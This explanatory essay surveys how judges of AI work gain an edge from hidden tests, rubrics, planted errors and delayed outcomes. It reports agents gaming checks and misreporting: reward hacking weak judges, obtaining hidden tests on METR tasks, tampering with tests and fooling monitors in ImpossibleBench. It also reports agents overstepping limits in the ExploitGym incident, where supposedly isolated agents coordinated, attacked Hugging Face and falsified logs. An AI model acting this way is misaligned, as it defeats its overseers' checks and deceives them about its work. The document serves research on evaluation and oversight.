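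Every 25 steps, the team reviewed the criteria that the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a credit as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

| Judge in training | Wrong share of new credits, medicine | Wrong share of new credits, science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

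When the policy was trained against the weak judge, a growing share of its apparent progress was false. Its score on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When the policy was trained against the stronger judge, its HealthBench score was still rising at the end of training. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when the weak judge graded their medical answers.

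The judges mostly made familiar mistakes, such as accepting answers that met only part of a criterion, crediting claims that an answer merely implied, or accepting something that was only on the same general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but in nearly the same proportions. Training increased the number of mistakes but hardly changed those proportions. A mistake that judges rarely make on the untrained policy's answers can therefore still matter if the policy can easily write more answers that cause it.

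Plesner and colleagues saw a similar effect of judge ability when they gave a language model the tests as text instead of running them. The judge had to predict whether each program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's best score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when a computer ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652, even as the rewards from that judge went up. Both judges had the same tests, so the difference came from how well they could use them. Each result comes from a single run.

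A complete answer key may not prevent this either. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a model on factual questions, using GPT-4o as the judge and putting the right answer in the judge's prompt. They warn that less capable judges may accept very long wrong responses, which leads to reward hacking. They give no measurements, but the risk is plausible because a long response can mention the right answer among several others, and a weak judge may notice the match and miss the contradictions. A program that compares only short final answers would avoid that mistake.

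Even a capable judge is limited by what its rubric covers. After a policy was trained with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, strong judges that used the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while strong judges without it preferred the original model's. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, as the rubrics required, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Like the sufficiency judge, rubrics that mostly list things to include give the policy little reason to leave anything out.

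The training reward can't reveal these problems, because it rises whether the policy improves or exploits the judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes monitoring them by grading the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family, on questions unlike those used in training. Frontier judges are expensive to run this often, and they can be wrong too. Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a measure that needs no judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then computed how much less probable the same answers were without the rubric. With the weak judge, this difference stopped shrinking in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the peak in the three frontier judges' scores. The training reward kept rising almost to the end.

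## What happens when the model finds out what the judge knows?

A judge's verdicts reveal what it knows only gradually, but a policy that gets the information directly can end the judge's advantage at once. The policy may have seen the information in its training data, may be able to access it while working, or may infer it from the task.

The harm depends on what leaks. If an answer key leaks, a correct answer no longer shows that the policy can solve such problems, and if tests leak, the judge may accept wrong programs. Giving the agent read access to the environment state does less damage, because an agent asked to cancel an order still has to get it cancelled to pass the judge's check, even if it can see the order's status.

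### Answers in the training data

Contamination means that a benchmark's questions or answers were in a model's training data. It can happen unintentionally. Many benchmarks are on the public web, and Claude Opus 4.6's training data, for example, included public web pages up to May 2025, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026).

A simple model shows the effect on scores. Suppose a policy can really solve a share a of the questions, a share c of all questions has leaked, and the policy remembers every leaked answer. If the leaked questions are no harder or easier than the rest, its score is

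a + c(1 − a).

With 10% of the questions leaked, a policy that can solve 40% scores 46%, and one that can solve 90% scores 91%. Contamination therefore helps weak policies most, and it narrows the gap between these two from 50 points to 45.

The most direct protection is to use questions newer than the model. *CoHARL* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent based on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a model from February 2026, and tested it on 110 tasks dated after March 2026. Before this training, the model solved 17.3% of the new tasks and 44.2% of SWE-bench Verified, which has been public since 2024. Contamination may explain part of the difference, but the new tasks may also be harder, and the two scores alone can't separate these explanations.

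New questions are also scarce. With 110 tasks and one attempt at each, a score near 28% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The questions may also end up in the next model's training data. A developer who keeps replacing them has to work out whether a change in the score came from the model or from the new set.

### Answers within reach during the task

An agent that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if they were never in its training data. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes three levels of leakage. At the lowest level, the search results include pages about the benchmark itself. At the middle level, the agent finds the context of the question, such as the article it was based on. At the highest level, the agent finds the answer and only has to copy it. The middle level is hard to judge because research tasks often require finding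 the right article.

In March 2026, Anthropic corrected Claude Opus 4.6's scores on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web searches, after improving its method of detecting cheating. In a run with several cooperating agents, the new method flagged 11 solutions the model had reached in unintended ways. Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran those questions again. The model got 8 of the 11 right, and its score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6. That model got 5 of 11 flagged questions right the second time, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%.

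Rerunning the questions is fairer than marking them wrong, because a model that found a leaked answer might have answered correctly without it. In a single-agent run, Anthropic marked three flagged solutions wrong, which lowered Opus 4.6's score by 0.24 points. At that rate, marking all 11 wrong in the other run would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points.

Cheating had a much larger effect when METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR was measuring the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used a strategy the task ruled out. In some runs, the model obtained information about the hidden tests or the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than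 for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

| How METR treated the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first figure is about the same as Claude Opus 4.6's, and the last is nearly seven working weeks, as noted in Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Estimates this high depend largely on a few long tasks, which is probably why cheating mattered so much more here than on BrowseComp. When METR left out the cheating runs, it had no data for several of those tasks.

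METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting every cheating run as a failure probably underrates the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly, while any cheating that METR missed would inflate its score. Because the leaks left METR without a reliable measurement, it relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond the state of the art.

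Sometimes another model tries to give the policy access to the hidden tests. Chen and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, rewrite the harness, the program that gives a policy its prompts and tools and passes back the results. The starting version kept the hidden tests from the policy, and a check screened each rewrite for attempts to restore access. In one search, the check rejected all six proposals for this reason, so the search produced no usable harness. In the main training run, the team inspected the code of five harnesses that had passed the check and found no access to the tests. Six proposals from one search are too few to estimate how common such attempts are, and Chen and colleagues caution that information could still reach the policy in other ways.

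### Working out what the judge will check

A policy may also infer the judge's information from the task, without finding leaked material. Agents tried hard to do this in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had received tasks that were accidentally impossible.

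Within hours, the agents could produce the required data for any of their tasks without breaking into anything. The data was meant to be observational, available only through a successful break-in, but the benchmark generated it by a rule that the agents could reconstruct, which made it derivable. Fresh random data for each run would have avoided this weakness but made the test somewhat less repeatable.

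The agents concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the data. METR understands that OpenAI had not implemented that check, and that the reconstructed data would have passed. The agents' mistake kept them from relying on that data, but it also gave them a reason to find out more about the scorer. METR concluded that learning about the scorer, more than stealing answers, seemed to be the main motive for the attack. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds in a summary that some agents joined for other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks.

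The agents also falsified evidence that they expected the scorer to read. About 7% of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained falsified command results. All the falsifications it found were small trials, but they show that these agents could alter a log that a judge might have treated as independent. The counts are approximate because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

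In ordinary coding tasks, the description can reveal what the tests check. Cuadron and Gupta had a model write each description from the developers' hidden tests, then had models from three different families compare the description with the tests and revise it until all three accepted it. Otherwise, an agent could fail for leaving out something nobody had asked for. But a description that covers everything in the tests also makes them easier to predict, so a developer can't make hidden tests both completely fair and completely unpredictable.

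### Keeping the tests out of reach

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how agents' cheating changes when they lose access to the tests. They altered the tests for 349 SWE-bench Verified tasks to contradict the instructions, and told the agents to follow the instructions. An agent could pass only by violating the instructions, so the pass rate measured cheating. In one version, each altered test required two incompatible results. With full access to the tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks, and the average across the eight models tested was 38%.

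Hiding the tests reduced the pass rate to almost zero, but the agents also did worse on the original, solvable tasks. Giving the agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance. This prevented them from tampering with the tests, which was the main way Claude models cheated, but they could still tailor their code to the tests they saw.

An agent that can't see a contradictory test has little chance of passing it, whether or not it is willing to cheat, so the fall to almost zero doesn't mean that the agents had become more honest. Zhong and colleagues found that most of the few remaining passes came from solutions that seemed designed to accommodate unexpected tests, which is a mild form of predicting them.

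Leaving the tests visible and watching for cheating worked less well. Given a record of the agent's work, Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65% of the cheating on these tasks, and Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50%. Some agents gave plausible reasons for what they had done, and the monitors accepted them. Stricter instructions and a way to report a faulty task greatly reduced cheating by some models. GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% when it had the option to stop and ask for human help, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

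Hiding the tests works only if the agent can't reach them another way. Cuadron and Gupta ran their grader in a separate container, an isolated computing environment, and copied in only the code that the agent had committed, so the hidden tests never entered the agent's workspace. This requires a second environment for every agent, and the judge can examine only what was copied. The copied code can't show what the agent did along the way, and if an agent acts on outside systems, such as a payment provider, a complete copy may be impossible.

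A judge can also keep its tests secret by giving less feedback, but agents then correct fewer of their mistakes. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents only that their work had failed, the agents repaired between a tenth and a third of the failures. When told which test had failed, they repaired between a quarter and a half. The bare failure message still raised the share of 20-request chains that agents completed from 51% to 59% when it was given after every failed request.

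Feedback can encourage cheating even when agents can already see the tests. Zhong and colleagues gave agents access to the tests and compared a single submission with repeated submissions and feedback. Repeated submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original tasks from 80% to 83%, and the cheating rate on the impossible ones from 33% to 38%. Since the agents could already read the tests, the feedback probably encouraged cheating by telling them that their honest attempts had failed.

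### When the policy can predict the tests

Hiding tests, grading a copy and limiting feedback don't help if the policy can work out the tests from the description. Replacing the tests doesn't help much either if the new ones come from the same process, because a policy that predicted the first set can probably predict the second.

A judge is more robust if it draws its tests at random after the policy has submitted its work. Suppose it checks a sorting function on lists of ten numbers, each from 0 to 99. There are 10²⁰ such lists, too many for the policy to store the answers in advance, even if it knows exactly how the judge draws them. The policy has to write code that sorts them. But it can ignore inputs the judge never draws, such as empty lists or lists with negative numbers.

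This protection requires a trusted way to find the right result for each new input. That is easy for sorting, since a short program can check that the output is in order and contains the same numbers as the input, but much harder for a compiler. Random draws also give some submissions harder tests than others, though a developer comparing finished policies can avoid this by waiting until all submissions are in and then drawing one set of tests for all of them.

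Random checks work for environment state too. Suppose an agent has to correct 200 customer records and corrects only 150. If it knows which ten records the judge will look up, it can include those ten and pass every time. If the judge picks ten at random afterwards, it will find at least one uncorrected record about 95% of the time. The contents of the records are observational, but the agent may easily predict which ones the judge will check if that choice is fixed. The agent must also be unable to change the records once the judge has chosen.

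A second judge not used in training can reveal that a policy has tailored its work to the first judge. It can't prevent this, and it can miss the problem if both judges use the same kind of test. The second judge therefore needs different kinds of checks, which someone has to write and keep out of training. It also becomes less independent if developers repeatedly use its scores to choose between policies.

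It is therefore risky for a judge to depend on keeping derivable information secret, because a policy may learn to predict it without any leak. As policies improve, protection has to come from checks that cover enough of the task that a policy can pass them only by doing all of it.

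## Can a judge have such an advantage on open-ended real-world tasks?

Suppose a company asks a model to plan its entry into a market that nobody has entered before. No existing plan or database contains the right strategy, so someone would have to write a reference for the judge. That reference can correct the model only if its author plans at least as well as the model does. Otherwise, it will contain the kinds of errors the judge needs to catch. But a company that has such an author has no capability gap to close. On this argument, privileged information can replace ability only on tasks that someone capable has already done, which are the tasks where the model is least needed.

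The person who prepares the judge's information doesn't have to do the same task under the same conditions as the policy, contrary to what the argument assumes. They may have weeks when the policy has hours, may start from the answer and build the task around it, or may have already done the work without publishing it. The information can also come from later events, in which case nobody has to be capable of working it out.

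### Rubrics and finished work from experts

Experts can give a judge part of the answer in a rubric that the policy doesn't see. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues used such rubrics to judge how well agents replicated the results of 20 machine learning papers. The agents had to write all the code themselves, and they saw each paper but not its rubric. The team wrote each rubric with one of the paper's authors, and together the rubrics contain 8,316 requirements that a judge marks as met or not met. Where necessary, the judge also received reference notes that the agents didn't have.

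The table shows how well several judges, all using the rubrics, matched human graders on partial replications of five papers.

| Judge | F1 | Cost per submission |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.59 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

As an agent replicating papers, o3-mini earned only 2.6% of the available credit, compared with 21.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best agent. Yet as a judge with the rubric, it did almost as well as o1. Its low score as an agent came partly from trouble with tools and from stopping early, so it may have understood the papers better than the score suggests. The experiment also had no judge without a rubric, so we can't tell how much of the 0.83 came from the rubric. GPT-4o-mini had the same rubrics but did little better than guessing, so ability clearly still mattered.

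In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B, Llama3-70B and GPT-4.1 score two answers to each of 490 medical questions, one correct and one convincing but false. With one general rubric for every question, the three judges differed considerably in how often they scored the correct answer higher. They differed less with rubrics that listed specific facts, as one would expect if the rubric were replacing the judge's own medical knowledge. When the team removed the fact-checking criteria, the score on the hardest pairs fell from 0.792 to 0.662, where 0.5 is chance. Tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. The test favoured the specific rubrics, because they drew on the background text supplied with the correct answers.

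### How closely these judges match experts

HealthBench (2025) is a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Its standard judge, GPT-4.1, had a macro-F1 of 0.709 against physicians' markings (the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met"). *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated the comparison on a sample of 3,000 responses and got 0.707. But physicians marked only 34 general criteria that HealthBench shares across conversations. The check did not include the criteria written for a particular conversation, which are more likely to give the judge a fact it lacks.

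Physicians don't agree with each other much more often than judges agree with them. *JHealthBench-L* (2026) examined 52 HealthBench cases, on which judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 for agreement with physicians, and physicians scored 0.728 for agreement with each other. In the Japanese version of the benchmark, two physicians gave the same marking on 75.6% of 911 items, for a kappa of 0.512. If both were right equally often and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 86% of the time. So either experts misapply a fair number of criteria even when they have the rubric, or the criteria are too vague to have one right reading.

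Changing the judge can also change a ranking, even when the rubric stays the same. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, GPT-5.1 marked fewer criteria as met than a physician-aligned judge did for each of the 11 models they graded. Two models appeared in both judges' top three.

Experts can also supply finished work instead of a rubric. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and supplied the finished product, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. Other professionals then compared the model's product with the expert's without knowing which was which. An automated grader built on GPT-5 made the same comparisons for 220 of the tasks. Its agreement with the experts was 65.7%, compared with 70.8% between the experts themselves. On this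 measure a tie counts as half agreement, so a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%.

The expert's product becomes less useful as an answer key as models improve. Experts already rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as at least as good as the human ones, so a difference between the two was no longer a sign of a mistake by the model. The automated grader was also less reliable on work from capable OpenAI models, possibly because it favoured writing like its own. *BRIDGE* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to grade GDPval work on a five-point scale without the expert's product, and describes the result as at best a proxy for the experts' preferences.

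### What expert information costs

Each PaperBench rubric took several weeks from first reading to final approval, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train other people to write good ones. A rubric saves the tens of hours an expert would need to grade each submission by hand, but judging is still too expensive for some purposes. One of Egashira and colleagues' training runs on arithmetic used 128,000 verdicts, which would cost about $8.4 million at o3-mini's $66 per submission.

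The 220 GDPval tasks each took an expert 9.5 hours on average, with a median of 5. (These estimates are rough; *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) gives a median of 2.34 hours for GDPval, and 4.0 hours for 83 further tasks that come with both rubrics and expert products.) Comparing two products took another expert more than an hour, so nine comparisons per task add up to roughly 2,000 hours of expert time for each model tested.

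Developers can spread the cost of a rubric over many models, but only while it stays out of the models' training data. According to *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026), one GDPval task has a public rubric worth 54 points, so a model may already have been trained on the criteria its judge will use. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, publishes all its rubrics and checking programs so that anyone can reproduce its results. Agents' Last Exam keeps its reference outputs hidden, which preserves the judge's advantage but makes the results harder for outsiders to check.

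These projects don't fully answer the original doubt, because in each of them people could do the task, or already had. For *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of questions about spreadsheets, professionals started from work on which frontier models had failed them. They could write a useful rubric because they were better than the models at that work. A rubric can still help somewhat on tasks that people can't do, because a person can often list requirements without being able to meet them. Someone who can't design a bridge may know what load it has to carry. But the list covers only the requirements its author thought of.

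### Planting an error and looking for it

Hiding an error in a document is easier than finding one. An accountant can add a false invoice to a company's books in a few minutes and then ask an agent to audit them. The judge is told which invoice is false, so it can check the agent's report even if it couldn't audit the books itself. This works even if the agent is a much better auditor than the accountant, because the accountant added the error and didn't have to find it.

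The method also shows what a judge overlooks. Farrow and colleagues had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions and had another model insert one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication. They then scored both versions with HealthBench's rubrics and judge. Most often the two versions received the same score. Counting ties as half, the original answer scored higher in 59.9% of pairs. The result was close to chance on HealthBench Professional, which has about two criteria per question, compared with eleven for HealthBench.

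The inserted errors were serious. Twelve clinical reviewers assessed 117 pairs, with two reviewers per pair, and in 80.3% of the reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. They strongly agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could have this effect, yet the rubrics were especially poor at detecting those errors. A physician writing a rubric can foresee that an answer might fail to send a patient to hospital, but can't list every wrong number it might contain.

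Checking claims against search results caught many of the errors the rubrics had missed. In 380 pairs with tied scores, this check flagged the inserted error about 78% of the time. But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers, and nobody verified which of those flags were correct.

Knowing where the error lies also helps a judge grade models that review other models' work. A reviewer can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and a judge that knows only that the solution is flawed would count this as a success. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore collects solutions in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban, with experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed ones. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini at telling sound solutions from flawed ones,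 but worse at identifying the error.

The same paper gives a rough measure of how much a correct solution helps in finding an error. On the science questions, the best model without the correct solution identified the first error in 69.1% of flawed solutions, while o3, given the correct solution alongside the flawed one, identified it in 78.5%. The correct solution itself may account for less than this 9.4-point difference, because the 95% intervals overlap slightly and o3 was also told which solution was flawed. On mathematics, the figures were 87.4% without the correct solution and 90.5% with it.

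Experts' notes can also be an unreliable answer key. Some of the programming examples are arguments that correctly say a program is wrong but give the wrong reason. When human programmers explained what was wrong with these arguments, their explanations matched the recorded explanation only 26.4% of the time.

### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Software engineers have long used planted errors to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose an editor plants 20 errors in a report, and the judge finds 16 of them along with 8 real ones. If the judge finds real errors at the same 80% rate, the report had 10 and 2 remain. But if real errors are harder to spot and the judge finds only 40% of them, the report had 20 and 12 remain. The judge's counts are the same in both cases, so the estimate is accurate only to the extent that planted errors are as hard to find as real ones.

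Neither Farrow and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues measured how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones, and both teams name this as a limitation. The medical flaws in *FindTheFlaws* are natural, since models made them all while trying to answer correctly. Experts wrote the flaws in the science solutions, and models produced those in the mathematics solutions. These sets also differ in subject and question type, so comparing their detection rates can't isolate the effect of planting. Recchia and colleagues add that a model trying to deceive its judge might make errors of yet another kind.

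The errors Farrow and colleagues inserted were also small edits to otherwise unchanged answers. This made the comparison clean but excluded faults that affect a whole piece of work, such as analyzing the wrong question. Similarly, an agent in the audit could find the false invoice and still give the company bad advice about everything else.

### Waiting for the outcome

Nobody has to know the answer at the time of the task if events will reveal it later. Forecasting is the simplest case. Suppose an event has a true probability q and the policy gives it a probability f. Afterwards, a judge sets Y to 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, and subtracts (f − Y)² from the policy's reward. The average penalty is

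E[(f − Y)²] = q(1 − q) + (f − q)².

The policy can't change the first term, and the second is smallest when f equals q, so an accurate probability earns the best reward on average. The judge needs no forecasting skill because it only compares two numbers. The outcome doesn't exist yet when the policy answers, so no policy can look it up, however capable.

A single outcome is weak evidence, though. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% still scores worse than one who says 50% in the 30% of cases where it doesn't happen. The better forecaster's expected lead reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 independent questions of this kind. Training also needs quick verdicts, and a question that resolves in a year provides no reward until then. A developer can avoid the wait by asking about events that have already happened, as long as they happened after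 the policy's training data ends and the policy can't search for the results.

Outcomes can also improve ratings of advice. Suppose a model tells a traveller that she doesn't need a visa. If she rates the answer straight away, she may rate it highly even if it is false, because she can't tell. If she rates it after the trip, she knows whether the border guards let her in. This delayed rating is called hindsight feedback. To save time, a developer can have another model simulate the trip, but the simulated guards can apply only the visa rules that this second model has learned, so the rating again depends on a model's ability.

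The visa has a clear outcome that follows directly from the advice. A business strategy is much harder to judge by its outcome, because good strategies can fail and bad ones can succeed. Suppose that half of all strategies are good, and that good ones succeed 70% of the time and bad ones 50%. Learning whether a strategy succeeded then provides only 0.03 bits of information about whether it was good, compared with one bit for looking up a cancelled order. A company also can't collect many of these outcomes, because it can usually try only one strategy in a given market.

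A judge can also wait for the result of a scientific experiment. This takes little ability, but someone still has to run the experiment.

### People who already know the result

Researchers often know the answer to a question for months before they publish it. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used this period to judge AI agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was how to map and control the personas of language models, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is working on data unlike its training data. To answer each question and write a paper, the agent had six days, $3,000 of computing credit for its own use, and further credit for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's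 version as they would a conference submission.

Both reviewers rejected the papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of hours of experiments on rented processors. But they tested their ideas on small or hand-picked data, gave up on promising ones too early and drew conclusions that the evidence didn't support. In the second project, the agent failed several times to build a detector, then argued that no detector of the intended kind could exist. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". If the authors' own detector works, they also know that the conclusion is false, whereas a reviewer without their results would have to build a detector to find out.

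The agents couldn't find the authors' results online or remember them from training. A repeat of the detector project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software had most of the same problems. Ordinary peer review is a weak alternative. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions.

It is less clear how much the private knowledge contributed. The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which didn't have the original papers. An AI reviewer that saw only the finished draft never recommended acceptance and raised many of the authors' main objections, mixed in with minor ones. Its usual verdict was a weak reject, more lenient than the authors'. Another AI tool recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the study can't show whether the stricter reviewer could recognise a good paper,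 since both of the agents' papers were bad.

The authors might also have judged the papers unfairly. They knew that an AI had written them, and after spending months on their own approach to the question, they might have undervalued a different one. They think the papers were bad enough that this didn't affect the outcome. It could affect the outcome for a better paper, much as a single reference can mislead a judge when several answers are acceptable.

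The faults described in the paper are very different from a wrong dose in an otherwise sound answer. Poor choices of data and ideas abandoned too soon affected the whole project, and an experimenter could hardly plant such faults by changing a sentence.

Each review took an expert days, and Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. An AI judge could use the same information with less expert time if a paper's authors gave it their unpublished manuscript, although it would still have to decide how far a good answer may differ from theirs. This opportunity ends once the paper is public, because a future agent could read it before starting, and one of the two papers is already public. The method also only works on questions that people have already answered, so it can test whether agents can do research but can't judge an answer that is new to everyone.

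### Records of the work in use

Work that people use leaves records, such as crash reports, returned products and corrections to a draft. These observational records can cover far more situations than a set of tests. Suppose a program corrupts one file in 10,000. Catching an error that occurs at rate q with 95% confidence takes about 3/q tests, so a developer would need about 30,000. A thousand users who each save ten files a day provide that many trials in three days. But they also lose about one file a day until someone fixes the fault, so waiting for records from users is a poor way to judge medical advice or anything else where a failure does serious harm.

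Some of this information is available before the work reaches users. In PaperBench, the graders copied each agent's code to a fresh machine, ran it and gave the judge the output. Only results from this second run counted, so the agent could not get credit for results it had typed in. In *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of professional work such as credit memos and insurance appeals, the judge can act in the agent's environment to check what the agent produced.

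Records of use have gaps that more data won't fill. They exist only for work that somebody accepted, so they can't show whether the rejected work was better. Use also depends on more than the quality of the work. A lawyer may leave a memo unchanged because it is right or because she didn't have time to read it. The record still has to be interpreted, often by another model. According to Kirgis and colleagues, Anthropic has cited Claude's rising success rate on open-ended coding sessions as evidence of progress towards self-improvement, with a language model deciding which sessions succeeded.

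### Which tasks allow which information

The table sorts four tasks by what a judge could know about them and when.

| Task | Available before use | Available later | What neither covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal memo | A lawyer's rubric; a contradictory clause planted in the files | A court ruling, after months or years, for a few memos | Advice on disputes that never reach a court |
| Market strategy | A rubric for the arithmetic and the known facts | Sales, after a year or more, for the one strategy the company chose | How the other strategies would have done |
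| New experiment | A rubric for the method; another team's unpublished result, if there is one | The result, after weeks or months, and replications after that | Whether the question was worth asking |
| Software product | Hidden tests; logs from trial runs | Crashes and complaints, within days | Security holes that nobody has found; code that will be hard to change |

For the legal memo and the strategy, the early information covers the parts that are easiest to check. A policy trained on it could learn to get the clauses and the arithmetic right without improving its judgment. The same thing can happen in medicine, where training on rubrics made answers more complete but less accurate. Software is the most favourable of the four because useful information arrives early and often.

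Wei, who pointed out that advance work can make tasks easier to verify, is the most optimistic. His *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives five conditions for training AI on a task. People must agree on what a good solution is, and verification must be fast, work on many solutions at once, track quality closely and rank solutions by how good they are. He predicted in 2025 that within a few years AI would solve any solvable problem that meets all five. The AI reviewers' consistent rejections in the NeurIPS study offer some support for extending this to research. Kirgis and colleagues see the rejections as a sign that models may be better at recognising weak research than at producing strong research, and note that a reliable judge of research could drive quick progress through reinforcement learning.

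But they are sceptical about how far success on checkable tasks carries over. They argue that much research consists of choosing hypotheses and recognising when an approach has failed, which agents can't learn by improving a fixed score. Some of the team were already known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace, as they acknowledge in the paper. Farrow and colleagues conclude that a fixed rubric can't anticipate every important error, and that automated checks should supplement clinical review instead of replacing it. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts over their own automated grader.

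The two views conflict less than they seem to, because Wei's prediction covers only tasks that meet his conditions. The market strategy fails most of them, since people disagree about what a good strategy is, and the outcome takes a year or more to appear and depends heavily on luck. A rubric would make verification faster, but only for the parts of the strategy that the rubric's author already knew how to check.
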